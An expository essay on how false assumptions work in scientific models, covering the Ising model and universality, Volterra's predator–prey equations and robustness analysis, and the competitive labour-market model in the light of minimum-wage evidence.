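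The exponent β follows from the same numbers. A doubling takes the arrows 3.0 times as far from the critical temperature and multiplies their magnetisation by 2^(3 − 2.4815), or about 1.43. So a magnet three times as far below Tc has 1.43 times the magnetisation, which makes β 0.5185/1.587, or 0.327. The calculation does not use the strength of the coupling, the shape of the grid or the difference between an atom and a full cell.

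The exponent β does depend on some features of the system. It is 1/8 in two dimensions and about 0.37 for three-dimensional magnets whose atoms can point in any direction. Systems whose rules lead to the same fixed point have the same exponents and form a universality class. The Ising class contains most three-dimensional systems in which forces have a short range and a single number, such as density or magnetisation along one axis, measures the order. Pelissetto and Vicari point out in *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* (2002) that fluids lack the model's up-down symmetry and that crystals do not look the same in every direction. These differences produce different corrections to the power law, but both kinds vanish at the critical point.

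The critical temperature, by contrast, depends on everything in the original rules, because it is the temperature at which those rules lead to the fixed point. Blöte and colleagues simulated three versions of the model, using about two years of computing time on three workstations. The exponents below come from their separate fits for each version.

| Version of the model | Critical temperature, in units of J/k | β |
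|---|---|---|
| Coupling between nearest neighbours only | 4.51 | 0.324 ± 0.002 |
| Weaker coupling along the cube's diagonals added | 7.81 | 0.326 ± 0.002 |
| Arrows that can also be zero | 2.54 | 0.325 ± 0.002 |

The critical temperature varies by a factor of three while the exponent stays within its margin of error. To predict the critical temperature of iron fluoride, physicists would need to know how its atoms really interact. They can instead measure the temperature and choose J to match, but then the match is not evidence for the model.

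### Whether the model resembles anything

In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) draw a radical conclusion from this. They argue that such a model explains because physicists can show that the details that distinguish real systems from one another are irrelevant to their large-scale behaviour, not because the model shares features with those systems. Their main example is a relative of the Ising model called the lattice gas automaton, in which point particles hop along a hexagonal grid in six directions and turn by 60 degrees when they collide head-on. The average motion of many particles reproduces the flow of a real fluid through a pipe, which is fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls.

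Batterman and Rice accept that the automaton and the fluid share some features. In both, influences are local and momentum is conserved, and the hexagonal grid is symmetrical enough to imitate a fluid that has no preferred direction. But they think listing these features doesn't explain why the flow requires them, why nothing else matters, or why such different systems share them.

Marc Lange replied in 2015 that belonging to the same universality class is itself a common feature, so Batterman and Rice have not escaped the view they reject. He also argued that if membership of the class lets the model explain the fluid, it should also let the fluid explain the model, which no scientist would accept. And an explanation that appeals to a symmetry is not incomplete just because someone can ask where the symmetry comes from. Alexander Reutlinger, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups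 with Lange, likewise doubts that such explanations can do without common features. Povich, in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018), adds that the renormalisation group alone is not enough to answer the three questions.

McKenna defends the original account in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* (2021). On his reading, Batterman and Rice want to explain why many different systems behave alike, not why one particular fluid behaves as it does. The model is then one more system that fits the pattern and doesn't explain the fluid, so the question of which explains the other doesn't arise. This seems a good answer to the charge about direction. It is a weaker answer to the charge about common features, since a physicist still has to find out whether a given fluid belongs to the class.

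Molten salts and other ionic fluids show how hard it can be to tell whether a system has the features that members of the Ising class share. The electric force between ions has a long range, so many physicists expected these fluids to follow mean-field theory, and early experiments seemed to support this. Pelissetto and Vicari report a consensus that the fluids belong to the Ising class, although sometimes their Ising behaviour appears only extremely close to the critical point. The whole dispute was about whether these fluids have the shared features. Lange and Reutlinger therefore seem right that a modeller needs to check for those features before trusting the exponent, while Batterman and Rice are right that she can learn which features to check only from the renormalisation group.

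### Distortion all the way through

In *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* (2018), Rice questions whether models divide into accurate and inaccurate parts. He argues that in many models the false assumptions make the mathematics possible, so they distort the whole model and not just its irrelevant features. If so, de-idealisation, which worked for the gas laws, would be hopeless for these models, and the modeller would have to justify each model as a whole, for instance by universality.

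Rice extends this to biology. Eider ducks wintering in the Arctic dive for mussels most often at the beginning and end of the tidal cycle, when strong currents make diving least profitable. A model that finds the best schedule for a duck with a limited stomach and slow digestion predicts this pattern and fitted the observed dives better than two simpler models. Rice points out that such models assume an infinite population, offspring identical to their parents and unchanging selection, and that these assumptions misdescribe natural selection itself. He suggests that statistical laws play the role of renormalisation here, since the average of many independent events depends little on the details of each.

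The comparison seems too generous. For the Ising model, physicists can calculate how fast the main neglected detail fades. Nobody has done this for the evolution of ducks, and the only evidence for the eider model is that it matched the dives. Rice also allows a universality class to consist of one model and one target. In that case, saying that they belong to the same class adds little to saying that they behave alike, which the modeller was supposed to justify.

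### Infinitely many arrows

Rice's best evidence from physics is the thermodynamic limit, the assumption that the number of arrows is infinite. In a finite grid, every average is a ratio of finite sums of exponentials, so it changes smoothly with temperature, without a sharp corner. Without a field, its average magnetisation is zero at every temperature, because each arrangement has a mirror image with the same energy and so the same probability. Only an infinite grid has a true critical point. Robert Batterman concludes that physicists cannot explain the transition without the limit. Rice adds that the assumption distorts the process by which one direction comes to predominate, which is hardly irrelevant.

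John Norton, Jeremy Butterfield, and Tarun Menon and Craig Callender all think that a large finite system is enough. As the grid grows, its smooth curves approach the curve with the corner. In Norton's terms, a physicist can use that limiting curve as an approximation for a finite magnet without introducing an infinite magnet as an idealisation. Butterfield argues that the striking behaviour appears before the limit is reached. Menon and Callender question whether a phase transition has to be a mathematical corner.

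The size of the error supports them. In a cube with L arrows to a side, the transition is spread over a temperature range of roughly L^−1.587 times the critical temperature. For a cube with 40 arrows to a side, this is about 0.3 per cent of the critical temperature. For a magnet a few centimetres across, with a hundred million atoms to a side, it is about two parts in ten trillion, too little for any thermometer to detect. Such a magnet could in principle reverse itself, which is why its long-run average magnetisation is zero, but the wait would be immensely longer than the age of the universe.

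Batterman can reply that the fixed point exists only for an infinite grid, since a finite one runs out of arrows. But a grid with a hundred million atoms to a side allows about 26 doublings, which shrink the most persistent detail to less than a millionth of its original size, so the prediction of β does not need any more. How large a system has to be depends on how fast its details fade, and researchers must work this out separately for other models that assume infinite size, such as those of infinitely wide neural networks. Blöte and colleagues got their exponents from cubes of at most 64,000 arrows, although the formula they used to extrapolate from small cubes to large ones came from the renormalisation group.

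## Predators and prey: results that survive a change of assumptions

Ecologists can change the false assumptions in a model of animal populations in turn and see which of its results remain. Philosophers call this robustness analysis. Ecologists cannot calculate which details are irrelevant, as physicists can for the Ising model near the critical point. Philosophers' favourite example of robustness analysis comes from the fish markets of the northern Adriatic.

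In the early 1920s the Italian zoologist Umberto D'Ancona was studying the records of the markets at Trieste, Venice and Fiume (now Rijeka). He noticed that selachians, the group that includes sharks and rays, made up a larger share of the catch during the First World War, when boats fished less. At Fiume the yearly percentages were:

| 1914 | 1915 | 1916 | 1917 | 1918 | 1919 | 1920 | 1921 | 1922 | 1923 |
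|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.9 | 21.4 | 22.1 | 21.2 | 36.4 | 27.3 | 16.0 | 15.9 | 14.8 | 10.7 |

D'Ancona suspected that fishing kept predator numbers down and so helped the fish they ate. He asked his father-in-law, the mathematician Vito Volterra, for a proof (Ginoux, 2018, *The Paradox of Vito Volterra's Predator-Prey Model*).

### Volterra's two equations

Volterra published his answer in Italian in 1926. In the English version, Volterra (1928), in *Variations and Fluctuations of the Number of Individuals in Animal Species*, argued that so complex a subject had to start from "rough and simple" hypotheses. With x for the number of prey and y for the number of predators, his equations are

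dx/dt = rx − axy

dy/dt = bxy − my

The American Alfred Lotka had published the same pair in 1925, so ecologists call them the Lotka–Volterra equations. The term rx means that prey without predators multiply at a constant rate r, and the term my means that predators without prey die off at a constant rate m. The other two terms describe what happens when the species meet. Volterra assumed that they meet at random, like molecules in a gas, so the number of meetings is proportional to xy. The constant a measures how many prey these meetings remove, and b how many predators they add.

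Volterra's model assumes conditions that no real sea meets. The prey never run out of food. The predators never get full, eat only this prey and turn a meal into offspring at once. All the animals of a species are alike, whatever their age or size, and they breed all year round in a sea without seasons or hiding places. Volterra knew these assumptions were false, and Ginoux points out that he went on to study seasons, delays and systems of more than two species.

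Both populations stand still when the right-hand sides are zero, which happens at

x = m/b and y = r/a.

From any starting point other than the equilibrium, the two populations cycle. Prey multiply, predators multiply after them, the prey crash, and the predators starve until the prey recover. The average populations over a full cycle equal the equilibrium values. The predators' growth rate per head is bx − m, where x is the number of prey. Since the number of predators ends the cycle where it began, this rate must average zero, so x must average m/b. The same argument gives an average of r/a for the predators.

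Now let fishing remove both species at the same rate h. The prey's growth rate drops to r − h and the predators' death rate rises to m + h, so the averages become

x = (m + h)/b and y = (r − h)/a.

According to the Volterra principle, more fishing means more prey and fewer predators, as long as the fishing rate h stays below the prey's growth rate r. Fishing gives predators a second cause of death, so they need more prey to keep up their numbers. It also kills prey, so the prey population can withstand fewer predators.

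Suppose that r is 1 per year, m is 0.5 per year, and, with x and y measured in tonnes, a is 0.01 and b is 0.002. The last column of the table is for a version of the model in which the food supply can support at most 2,000 tonnes of prey.

| Fishing rate per year | Prey (tonnes) | Predators (tonnes) | Predators' share | Predators if prey have limited food (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 100 | 29% | 88 |
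| 0.1 | 300 | 90 | 23% | 75 |
| 0.4 | 450 | 60 | 12% | 38 |
| 0.7 | 600 | 30 | 5% | 0 |

Cutting the fishing rate from 0.4 to 0.1 raises the predators' share from 12 to 23 per cent, close to the change at Fiume between 1914 and the next three years. The match is no evidence for the model, because nobody measured these constants; they were chosen to give the right shares. The principle also concerns averages over whole cycles, which with these constants last at least eight and a half years, about twice as long as the war. If boats that had long fished at 0.4 suddenly switched to 0.1, predators in the model would make up 14 per cent of the fish after one year, 24 per cent after two and 36 per cent after three.

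### What limited food changes

To model a limited food supply for the prey, ecologists replace rx with rx(1 − x/K), where K is the largest population the food can support. The average number of prey does not change, since it depends only on the predators' equation. There are fewer predators than before, but they still decline as fishing increases, so the Volterra principle holds.

The model's other famous result, that the cycles go on for ever, does not survive a change of assumptions. In the original equations, the size of the cycles depends only on the starting numbers. If a storm pushes the two populations onto a wider cycle, they stay on it. With a K of 2,000 tonnes and no fishing, each small swing is a little over half the size of the one before, and after five cycles about 5 per cent of the original swing is left. A larger K makes the swings die out more slowly, but they still die out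 for any finite K. VBD Hub's *Predator–prey dynamics* notes that other small changes to the equations make the swings grow instead.

Sated predators can bring lasting cycles back. In the late 1950s the entomologist Crawford Holling had a blindfolded assistant tap a table to find sandpaper discs and set each one aside. She found more in a minute when there were more discs, but with diminishing returns. The Rosenzweig–MacArthur model combines predators whose catch levels off in this way with limited food for the prey. Its populations can cycle for ever, and the cycles settle to the same size whatever the starting numbers. In the 1930s, however, the Russian biologist Georgii Gause found that the predatory microbe *Didinium* ate every *Paramecium* in his test tubes and then starved. He got repeated cycles only by adding more of both every few days.

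The original model can give the right direction of change, but it is also a dangerous guide to how much to catch. In that model, the average catch of prey rises with the fishing rate until h reaches r, beyond which both species die out. At a rate of 0.9, the boats would land 630 tonnes of prey a year. If there is only enough food for 2,000 tonnes of prey, they would land 180 tonnes at that rate and could not sustain more than 420 at any rate.

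### How far the principle reaches

A proof in *The Volterra Principle Generalized* (2017) covers a whole class of models at once. Let the prey's growth rate per head be r f(x), where f never rises as the prey become more crowded, and let each predator eat p(x), which rises with the number of prey. At equilibrium the prey's growth just replaces what the predators eat, so

y/x = r f(x)/p(x).

If the predators' death rate rises, each predator must eat more for births to match deaths, which requires a larger x. A larger x raises p and does not raise f, and fishing has also lowered r, so there are fewer predators for each prey animal.

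The theorem is only about this ratio. In some models with sated predators, a small loss raises the numbers of both predators and prey, but only if the equilibrium is unstable. If the populations cycle, their averages need not equal the equilibrium. With sated predators, the average amount each predator eats over a cycle equals its equilibrium value, but this does not fix the average number of prey.

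The proof also suggests that the principle can fail if prey breed much better in large groups, or if predators eat less when prey are abundant, for instance because the prey are toxic. *The Volterra Principle Generalized* adds that it can fail even at a stable equilibrium. This seems mistaken for small losses, because the paper's own stability condition implies that predators decline as prey increase.

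### Levins and the independent lies

The American ecologist Richard Levins had given the general argument for comparing models in 1966. Modellers want models to be general, realistic and precise, but Levins thought that no model could be all three at once, because it would have too many constants to measure and equations too complicated to solve or understand. Many fisheries biologists gave up generality and modelled one stock in detail to predict its next few seasons. Physicists who took up Volterra's equations gave up realism. Levins preferred to give up precision and predict only whether a quantity would rise or fall.

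Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober replied in 1993 that the trade-off is not a general law. The equations with limited food seem to support them, since these equations include the original ones as the case where K is infinite, so they are both more general and more realistic. But scientists have to measure K before they can use these equations to make a numerical prediction, and Levins was mainly concerned with that sort of practical difficulty. In *Model Pluralism*, Veit (2020) goes further than Levins, arguing that scientists need several models for almost any aspect of a phenomenon.

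A modeller who accepts unrealistic assumptions has to check whether the result depends on them. Levins advised deriving the result from several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption. If all the models agree, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The philosopher William Wimsatt applied the idea to anything that people can detect by independent means, such as different senses or instruments, and stressed finding out where the agreement stops.

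Wimsatt also warned about models that only look independent. For years, most models of evolution suggested that natural selection between whole groups of animals could rarely have much effect. In 1978 the biologist Michael Wade showed that these models shared assumptions that made such selection weak, such as the assumption that migrants from all groups mix in one pool before founding new groups. In his experiments with flour beetles, selection between groups had large effects.

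Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, distinguish three ways of varying a model. A modeller can change the constants (parameter robustness), and the principle holds for all positive values of a, b, r and m as long as h is less than r. A modeller can also change which causes the model includes (structural robustness), for example by limiting the prey's food or letting predators get full. The third way is to change the kind of mathematics (representational robustness), which Weisberg and Reisman did with two computer programs that simulate individual animals step by step, with chance partly determining what happens to each. In these simulations too, when something killed animals of both species, the prey increased and the predators declined.

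### What agreement among models is worth

Orzack and Sober also attacked robustness analysis itself. If we know that one of several models is true, then anything they all imply is true. But modellers usually know that all their models are false, and in that case their agreement is not evidence about the world. Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova added in 2011 that modellers never vary every assumption, so one that all the models share may be responsible for the result. They concluded that robustness analysis is useful for discovering hypotheses but cannot confirm them. The same problem arises when climate models agree, or when every variation on Thomas Schelling's rule about neighbours produces segregation.

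Weisberg and Reisman state the Volterra principle for systems of two species, which is a shared assumption of this sort. Suppose that dolphins eat only the predatory fish, that the small fish have limited food, and that nets kill all three at the same rate. The number of predatory fish then depends on how many the dolphins need to maintain their own population, and more fishing raises that number. The small fish decline because both the extra predators and the nets kill more of them. More fishing therefore increases the predatory fish and reduces their prey, the reverse of what Volterra's equations predict. Varying the constants or the mathematics of a two-species model would not have revealed this.

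Levins answered in 1993 that he had never meant agreement among models to replace evidence, only to help find out how far a result extends. Michael Weisberg gave a more ambitious reply in 2006. He argued that robustness analysis supports the conditional claim that if a certain core structure is present and nothing else interferes, the result will follow. Ecologists already have evidence from elsewhere that equations of this type can describe populations, and that evidence gives the claim some support. They would still have to study the Adriatic to find out whether the structure is present there.

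Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni defended the method for economics in 2010. They separate assumptions about the causes under study from those that modellers make only to keep the mathematics manageable. The first kind needs support from observation. The second kind may be producing the result, but there is less reason to suspect this if the result survives when modellers replace them, even though nobody has observed anything new. On this view, the models are supposed to share their core, so it is no objection that they do. Jonah Schupbach made the related point in 2016 that a further model is useful if it rules out some other explanation of the result. The version with limited food was therefore quite useful, while a fifth model much like the first four would add almost nothing.

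These replies seem to answer Orzack and Sober, but they do not deal with the dolphins. The model assumes only two species to keep the mathematics manageable, so by Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni's own standard, modellers should vary that assumption. Volterra proved a version of the principle for equal numbers of predator and prey species, but he had to exclude any species that is both predator and prey, such as the predatory fish in this case.

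### Sharks, slugs and insecticides

The Adriatic records are weaker evidence than they look. The statistician Egon Pearson disputed the pattern in 1927. The Fiume records cover what people landed and sold. Some of their 95 categories combine several species, according to GBIF's *Historical landings from the Rijeka (Croatia) fish market between 1914 and 1932*.

Slow breeding alone can produce D'Ancona's pattern, so even perfect records of the shares would not show that predation caused the change. Suppose sharks and small fish never meet, each has its own limited food supply, and the sharks' growth rate is 0.5 while the small fish's is 1. Cutting the fishing rate from 0.4 to 0.1 would then increase the small fish by half and quadruple the sharks, raising the sharks' share from 12 to 27 per cent. The two explanations differ on whether small fish became scarcer during the war, which percentages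 cannot show.

Later records have the same weakness. *The role of fisheries and the environment in driving the decline* (Barausse and colleagues, 2014) combined northern Adriatic landings from 1945 to 2012 with surveys of the Chioggia fish market. Catch rates had fallen to 2.4 per cent of an earlier average for skates and 10.6 per cent for catsharks. The Volterra principle predicts such a decline under heavy fishing, but so does any model in which sharks breed slowly.

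Farms offer better tests, because researchers can leave some plots unsprayed. The principle implies that spraying an insecticide that kills both a pest and its predators may leave farmers with more of the pest. Textbooks usually cite Californian citrus growers, who had controlled the cottony cushion scale, a sap-sucking insect, with an imported Australian ladybird since about 1890. When they sprayed DDT in the 1940s, the ladybirds died and the scale insects came back. The usual account only compares the orchards before and after spraying.

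In a field experiment published in 2015, Margaret Douglas, Jason Rohr and John Tooker planted soya beans with and without an insecticide coating on the seed. The insecticide did not harm the slugs that ate the seedlings, but it poisoned the beetles that ate the slugs. Plots with coated seed had fewer predators, 19 per cent fewer soya plants and a 5 per cent lower yield. This supports half of the principle, that killing predators helps their prey, but it does not test what happens when the poison kills both predator and prey. Volterra's constant loss rate also does not allow for poison that reaches predators through their food. *Trophic transfer of pesticides* includes this route in a model of poisoned voles and the weasels and foxes that eat them, and the outcome in that model depends heavily on how farmers apply the poison.

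Arne Janssen and Paul van Rijn came closest to testing the whole principle in 2021. Their predator–prey models predicted that spraying could raise the average number of pests over a season wherever effective natural enemies were present, even if the poison killed the enemies less readily than the pests. They then pooled published field experiments that compared sprayed and unsprayed crops. Natural enemies were present in the great majority of cases, and in those cases spraying did not significantly reduce the pests. The loss of predators therefore seems to cancel much of the benefit of the poison, but the pooled results do not show the increase that Volterra's equations predict. Farmers also spray in bursts rather than at a constant rate, and a season may be too short for the populations to reach their new averages.

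## The competitive labour market: whether only predictions matter

In the standard economic model of a labour market, every firm knows how much revenue each extra worker would add and hires until the next one would add less than the wage. There are so many firms that none can influence the wage, so each pays the going rate. In the model, if a government sets a minimum wage above that rate, firms cut jobs. This is a prediction about the direction of a change, like Volterra's about fishing, but economists have far more data to test it with. Hardly any manager calculates what an extra worker would add, and economists have argued since the 1940s about whether that matters.

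### The dispute of 1946

Richard Lester, an economist at Princeton, sent questionnaires to manufacturers in the American South, asking what determined how many people they employed. Most gave far more weight to demand for their products than to wages. If wages rose, they said, they would rather improve their methods, buy machinery or try harder to sell than deliberately produce less. Lester also had evidence that, after a minimum wage narrowed the gap between southern and northern pay, some industries had added more jobs in the South, where labour had become relatively more expensive.

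Fritz Machlup replied in the same year with the example of a driver overtaking a lorry. In a theory of overtaking, the driver estimates the speeds of three vehicles and the distances between them, and works out how fast he can accelerate. A real driver just sizes up the situation and goes. In *Theories of the Firm* (1967), Machlup complained that readers had missed half the point. The theory cannot predict how fast Mr X will drive, or even whether fog will slow him down. If there are many cars on the road, it can predict that fog will slow traffic in general, but not by how much. With only a few cars, someone would have to study the drivers. He called the dispute over the economic theory a draw, because textbooks had kept it while journals went on publishing research on alternatives.

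### The expert billiard player

Milton Friedman turned this defence into a general doctrine in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. He argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions about the phenomena it is meant to explain, and that the realism of its assumptions is not a separate test.

Friedman's best-known example is an expert billiard player. We could predict his shots very well by supposing that he knows the mathematics of colliding balls, measures the angles by eye and solves the equations in an instant. He does none of this, but if he didn't somehow get nearly the same results, he wouldn't be an expert. Friedman thought the same of firms. A firm may set its prices by calculation, habit or luck, but if those prices are far from the most profitable ones, it will tend to lose money and close. The example therefore gives a reason to expect good predictions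 from a false assumption.

Friedman also argued that nobody can judge an assumption's realism in isolation. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum assumes zero air pressure. At the actual pressure of about 15 pounds per square inch, it works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather. Whether 15 is close enough to zero depends on what is falling and how accurate the answer has to be, and we find out by checking the prediction. Every theory leaves things out, so listing a theory's omissions achieves little until the critic offers a theory that predicts better.

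Friedman counted the conditions under which a theory works as part of the theory, so he did not think economists could apply it wherever they liked. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, calls the essay an "F-Mix", a pool of inconsistent ingredients from which readers can assemble several different positions. In a footnote, Friedman gave Lester some credit. He thought the questionnaires were largely irrelevant, but he considered changes in employment after changes in the minimum wage the right kind of evidence, and he noted that almost everyone else in the dispute had ignored it.

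### What the critics answered

Alan Musgrave replied in 1981 that "unrealistic assumption" covers three kinds of assumption. When an economist says "assume that the government balances its budget", he may mean that any deficit is too small to affect the result. Musgrave called this a negligibility assumption, and it may be true even if the budget doesn't balance. The economist may instead mean that his theory applies only to governments that do balance their budgets. This is a domain assumption, and the less often it holds, the less useful the theory is. Or he may be simplifying as a first step and plan to bring in deficits later, which makes the assumption heuristic. Friedman's claim that more significant theories tend to have more unrealistic assumptions is plausible for negligibility assumptions but wrong for domain assumptions.

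The assumption that each firm has to pay the going wage could be any of the three kinds of assumption. An economist who treats it as negligible has to show that employers' power over wages is too small to matter. If she treats it as a domain assumption, she has to find out which labour markets have enough competing employers for it to hold.

Herbert Simon objected that nobody had tested the prediction Friedman relied on, that firms end up near their most profitable position. To test it, an observer would have to know that position, and she is no better placed than the firm to work it out. Simon proposed instead a "principle of continuity of approximation", which says that if real conditions are close enough to the assumptions, the conclusions will be approximately right. On this view, false assumptions are a drawback that scientists accept because they cannot calculate everything. Simon's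 principle resembles Laymon's condition for gases, and it gives economists a reason to measure how close real conditions are to their assumptions.

Hausman (2007) makes a simpler objection in *The Philosophy of Economics*, the anthology he edited that includes Simon's comment. He grants for the sake of argument that economists want only correct predictions about a limited class of phenomena, but denies that checking those predictions is the only way to assess a theory. Someone buying a used car wants it only to drive well, but he would be foolish to rely on a road test and refuse to look under the bonnet, because the test covers a tiny part of the driving he plans to do. If he could test all of the car's future journeys, he wouldn't need to look. Economists likewise need theories for cases where they don't yet know the outcome. Hausman thinks inspecting a theory's assumptions matters most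 when the theory has failed or when someone wants to use it in new circumstances. He concedes that some faults don't matter, such as a broken air conditioner in a car used in Alaska.

In 1976 Robert Lucas described one way new circumstances can make a previously successful prediction fail. In the United States, unemployment fell from 6.7 per cent in 1961 to 3.5 per cent in 1969, while inflation rose from about 1 per cent to 5.5 per cent. Some economists thought this relation was stable, so a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But if workers and firms come to expect the inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and it no longer creates jobs. In 1975 unemployment was 8.5 per cent and inflation 9.1 per cent. Higher oil prices were partly to blame, but Lucas's argument does not depend on that episode. A relation fitted under one policy reflects how people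 behaved under that policy, and a new policy may change their behaviour.

Lucas's remedy was to model people's decisions using features that a new policy would not change, such as their tastes. Like Friedman, he did not object to unrealistic people in models, but he did not accept that a good record of predictions was enough. Friedman himself had warned in 1967 that the relation between inflation and unemployment would not last. He reached that conclusion by thinking about how workers form their expectations, not by extending the record, and this looks much like examining a model's assumptions as well as its predictions.

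### One minimum wage in two towns

Suppose the restaurants in a town would employ 100 × (20 − w) people at an hourly wage of w dollars, and 200 × (w − 5) people are willing to work in them. If many owners compete for staff, the wage settles at $10, where both numbers are 1,000. A minimum wage of $11 reduces employment to 900, while 1,200 people want jobs.

Now suppose one owner has all the restaurants, which economists call monopsony. To attract one more worker, he has to raise everybody's wage by half a cent. With 750 workers at $8.75 an hour, the next one would add $12.50 an hour to his revenue. Hiring her would also cost him $12.50, her own $8.75 plus $3.75 in rises for the others, so he stops hiring. A minimum wage of $10 removes his reason to stop, because he must now pay everyone $10 whether he hires her or not.

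| Minimum wage | Jobs with many employers | Jobs with one employer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 750 |
| $9.50 | 1,000 | 900 |
| $10.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $11.00 | 900 | 900 |
| $12.50 | 750 | 750 |
| $14.00 | 600 | 600 |

The single owner calculates just as perfectly as the competing ones. Lester and Machlup argued mainly about whether employers calculate, but the prediction reverses when employers can set the wage, which the competitive model assumes they cannot do. An employer can have some power over the wage without being the only one. Alan Krueger, in *The History of Economic Thought on the Minimum Wage*, attributed such power to frictions in the job market, which make it hard for workers to leave one employer for another. Simon's principle holds up reasonably well here, since an employer with only a little power would pay only a little less than $10, and the competitive model would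 then get the direction wrong only for very small rises.

### Restaurants on both sides of a border

On 1 April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage by 19 per cent, from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania kept its own at $4.25. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania shortly before the rise and again towards the end of the year. They counted each part-time worker as half a full-time one and published the results in 1994.

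| Average staff per restaurant | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.4 | 21.0 | +0.6 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.3 | 21.2 | −2.2 |

New Jersey gained 2.8 jobs per restaurant relative to Pennsylvania, with a standard error of 1.4. Earlier studies had suggested that a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage reduced teenage employment by 1 to 3 per cent. If restaurant staff responded in the same way, New Jersey should have lost between 0.4 and 1.2 jobs per restaurant. Paul Krugman recalled that he and most other economists had expected a clear loss (quoted in Econlib 2015, which disputes his reading of the evidence).

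Most of the 2.8 comes from the fall in Pennsylvania. The comparison therefore depends on an assumption of its own, that without the new law New Jersey's restaurants would have shrunk as Pennsylvania's did. Card and Krueger could partly check this by comparing restaurants within New Jersey. Those that had been paying $4.25 grew by 1.3 jobs on average, while those already paying $5 or more, which the law hardly affected, lost 2.0.

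David Neumark and William Wascher challenged the employment data. Managers surveyed by telephone may miscount their staff, so they collected payroll records from restaurants in the same areas. In 2000 they reported that employment in New Jersey had fallen by about 4 per cent relative to Pennsylvania, close to what economists had expected. Card and Krueger replied in the same journal, using records that employers had to file with the government. These showed little or no effect, and they concluded that the minimum wage rise had probably not changed employment, or had perhaps increased it slightly. They traced much of the fall in the other data to a single owner of Burger King restaurants, who had supplied many of the Pennsylvania records. Their revised conclusion is weaker than their 1994 one and seems safer.

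Even an increase in jobs would not have shown that the restaurants had monopsony power. A critic at Econlib points out that menu prices rose faster in New Jersey than in Pennsylvania, a difficulty Card and Krueger had also noticed. A restaurant that hires more workers would normally have to lower its prices to sell the extra meals. The higher prices fit a competitive market in which customers pay for the higher wages and buy almost as many meals as before.

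Some economists thought the question needed no evidence. Gautié (2019), in *How (and how much) does theory matter?*, reports that a distinguished economist told Card and Krueger at a seminar, "But theory is evidence too". Another asked Neumark why he was wasting his time confirming a loss of jobs that theory had already established. This is hard to reconcile with a doctrine that accepts false assumptions in a theory because its predictions will be tested.

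### Counting jobs by what they pay

Anything else that happens in one of the states can distort a comparison across a single border. Doruk Cengiz, Arindrajit Dube, Attila Lindner and Ben Zipperer therefore studied 138 increases in American states' minimum wages between 1979 and 2016. They counted jobs by hourly wage. When a state raises its minimum from $8 to $9, jobs that pay less than $9 should disappear from the count. If employers raise the pay for those jobs instead of cutting them, the jobs should reappear at $9 or a little above.

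They published their results in 2019. In the five years after a minimum wage increase, which averaged about 10 per cent, the number of jobs paying less than the new minimum fell by 1.8 per cent of total employment, and the number paying at or just above it rose by 2.1 per cent of total employment. The affected workers' average pay rose by 6.8 per cent. The number of their jobs rose by 2.8 per cent, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 3 per cent to a gain of more than 8. The method has an advantage over measuring total employment because it ignores changes among surgeons and lawyers, whose jobs a minimum wage can hardly affect.

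In 2024 Dube and Zipperer collected estimates from 72 published studies and, to make them comparable, expressed each as the percentage change in jobs for every 1 per cent rise in the affected workers' pay. The median was −0.13, which means that a 10 per cent rise in pay would reduce jobs by 1.3 per cent. In the town with many employers, a pay rise from $10 to $11 gives −1. Neumark and Peter Shirley reviewed the American studies in 2022 and found that the preferred estimate was negative in nearly four fifths of them. Both reviews can be right, because most estimates can be below zero while most are also small.

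A small effect does not refute the competitive model either, which by itself predicts only that jobs will not increase. The number of jobs lost depends on how easily employers can replace workers or raise prices, which economists have to measure. The studies do count against the confident prediction of substantial job losses that many economists once drew from the model.

José Azar and colleagues examined the assumption itself, as Hausman recommends. In a 2024 paper, they measured how concentrated hiring was among employers in local labour markets, and compared how the number of low-paid retail jobs changed when the minimum wage rose. Jobs fell where many employers competed. The losses were smaller where fewer employers were hiring, and the estimated effect on jobs was positive in the most concentrated markets. Small towns with few employers also differ from cities in other ways, but this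 is the pattern one would expect from the two columns of the table.

Friedman could fairly reply that Azar and colleagues tested a prediction, and that a theory which allows for employers' power is the better rival he had asked critics to supply. He seems right that predictions finally decide between the two theories. But his doctrine was a poor guide to finding the rival, because economists found it by asking which false assumption might be causing problems. He was also too hopeful about how quickly evidence would settle disputes. In 1953 he used the minimum wage as an example of a dispute that better predictions might resolve. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls him "dead wrong" about that, though it agrees with his objections to the policy.

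### How large a rise

Cengiz and colleagues found no clear loss of jobs even at the highest minimum wages they studied, which were 59 per cent of the state's median wage. Cities and states have since tried larger and faster increases. Seattle's minimum went from $9.47 at the start of 2015 to as much as $13 in 2016. Researchers at the University of Washington estimated that low-wage workers lost about 9 per cent of their hours while their hourly pay rose by 3 per cent. A team at Berkeley, which looked only at restaurants and other food businesses, found no loss of jobs. The Washington data left out firms with several branches. The Washington researchers also conceded in their published version that their overall figure probably overstated the loss, because some of the jobs counted as lost had started to pay more than the wage at which they stopped counting.

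In April 2024 California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour, or by 25 per cent. Denis Sosinskiy and Michael Reich at Berkeley estimated that average pay rose by 8 or 9 per cent and prices by about 1.5 per cent, and they found no significant loss of jobs. Jeffrey Clemens, Olivia Edwards and Jonathan Meer reported in 2025 that fast-food employment had fallen by 2.7 per cent relative to the rest of the country, or 3.2 per cent after allowing for earlier trends. Their middle estimate was a loss of 18,000 jobs. They counted from September 2023, when the state passed the law, because employers may adjust before a rise takes effect. If both the pay estimate and the 3.2 per cent are right, and hours per worker did not change, California's fast-food workers as a group still earned about 5 per cent more than they would have without the rise.

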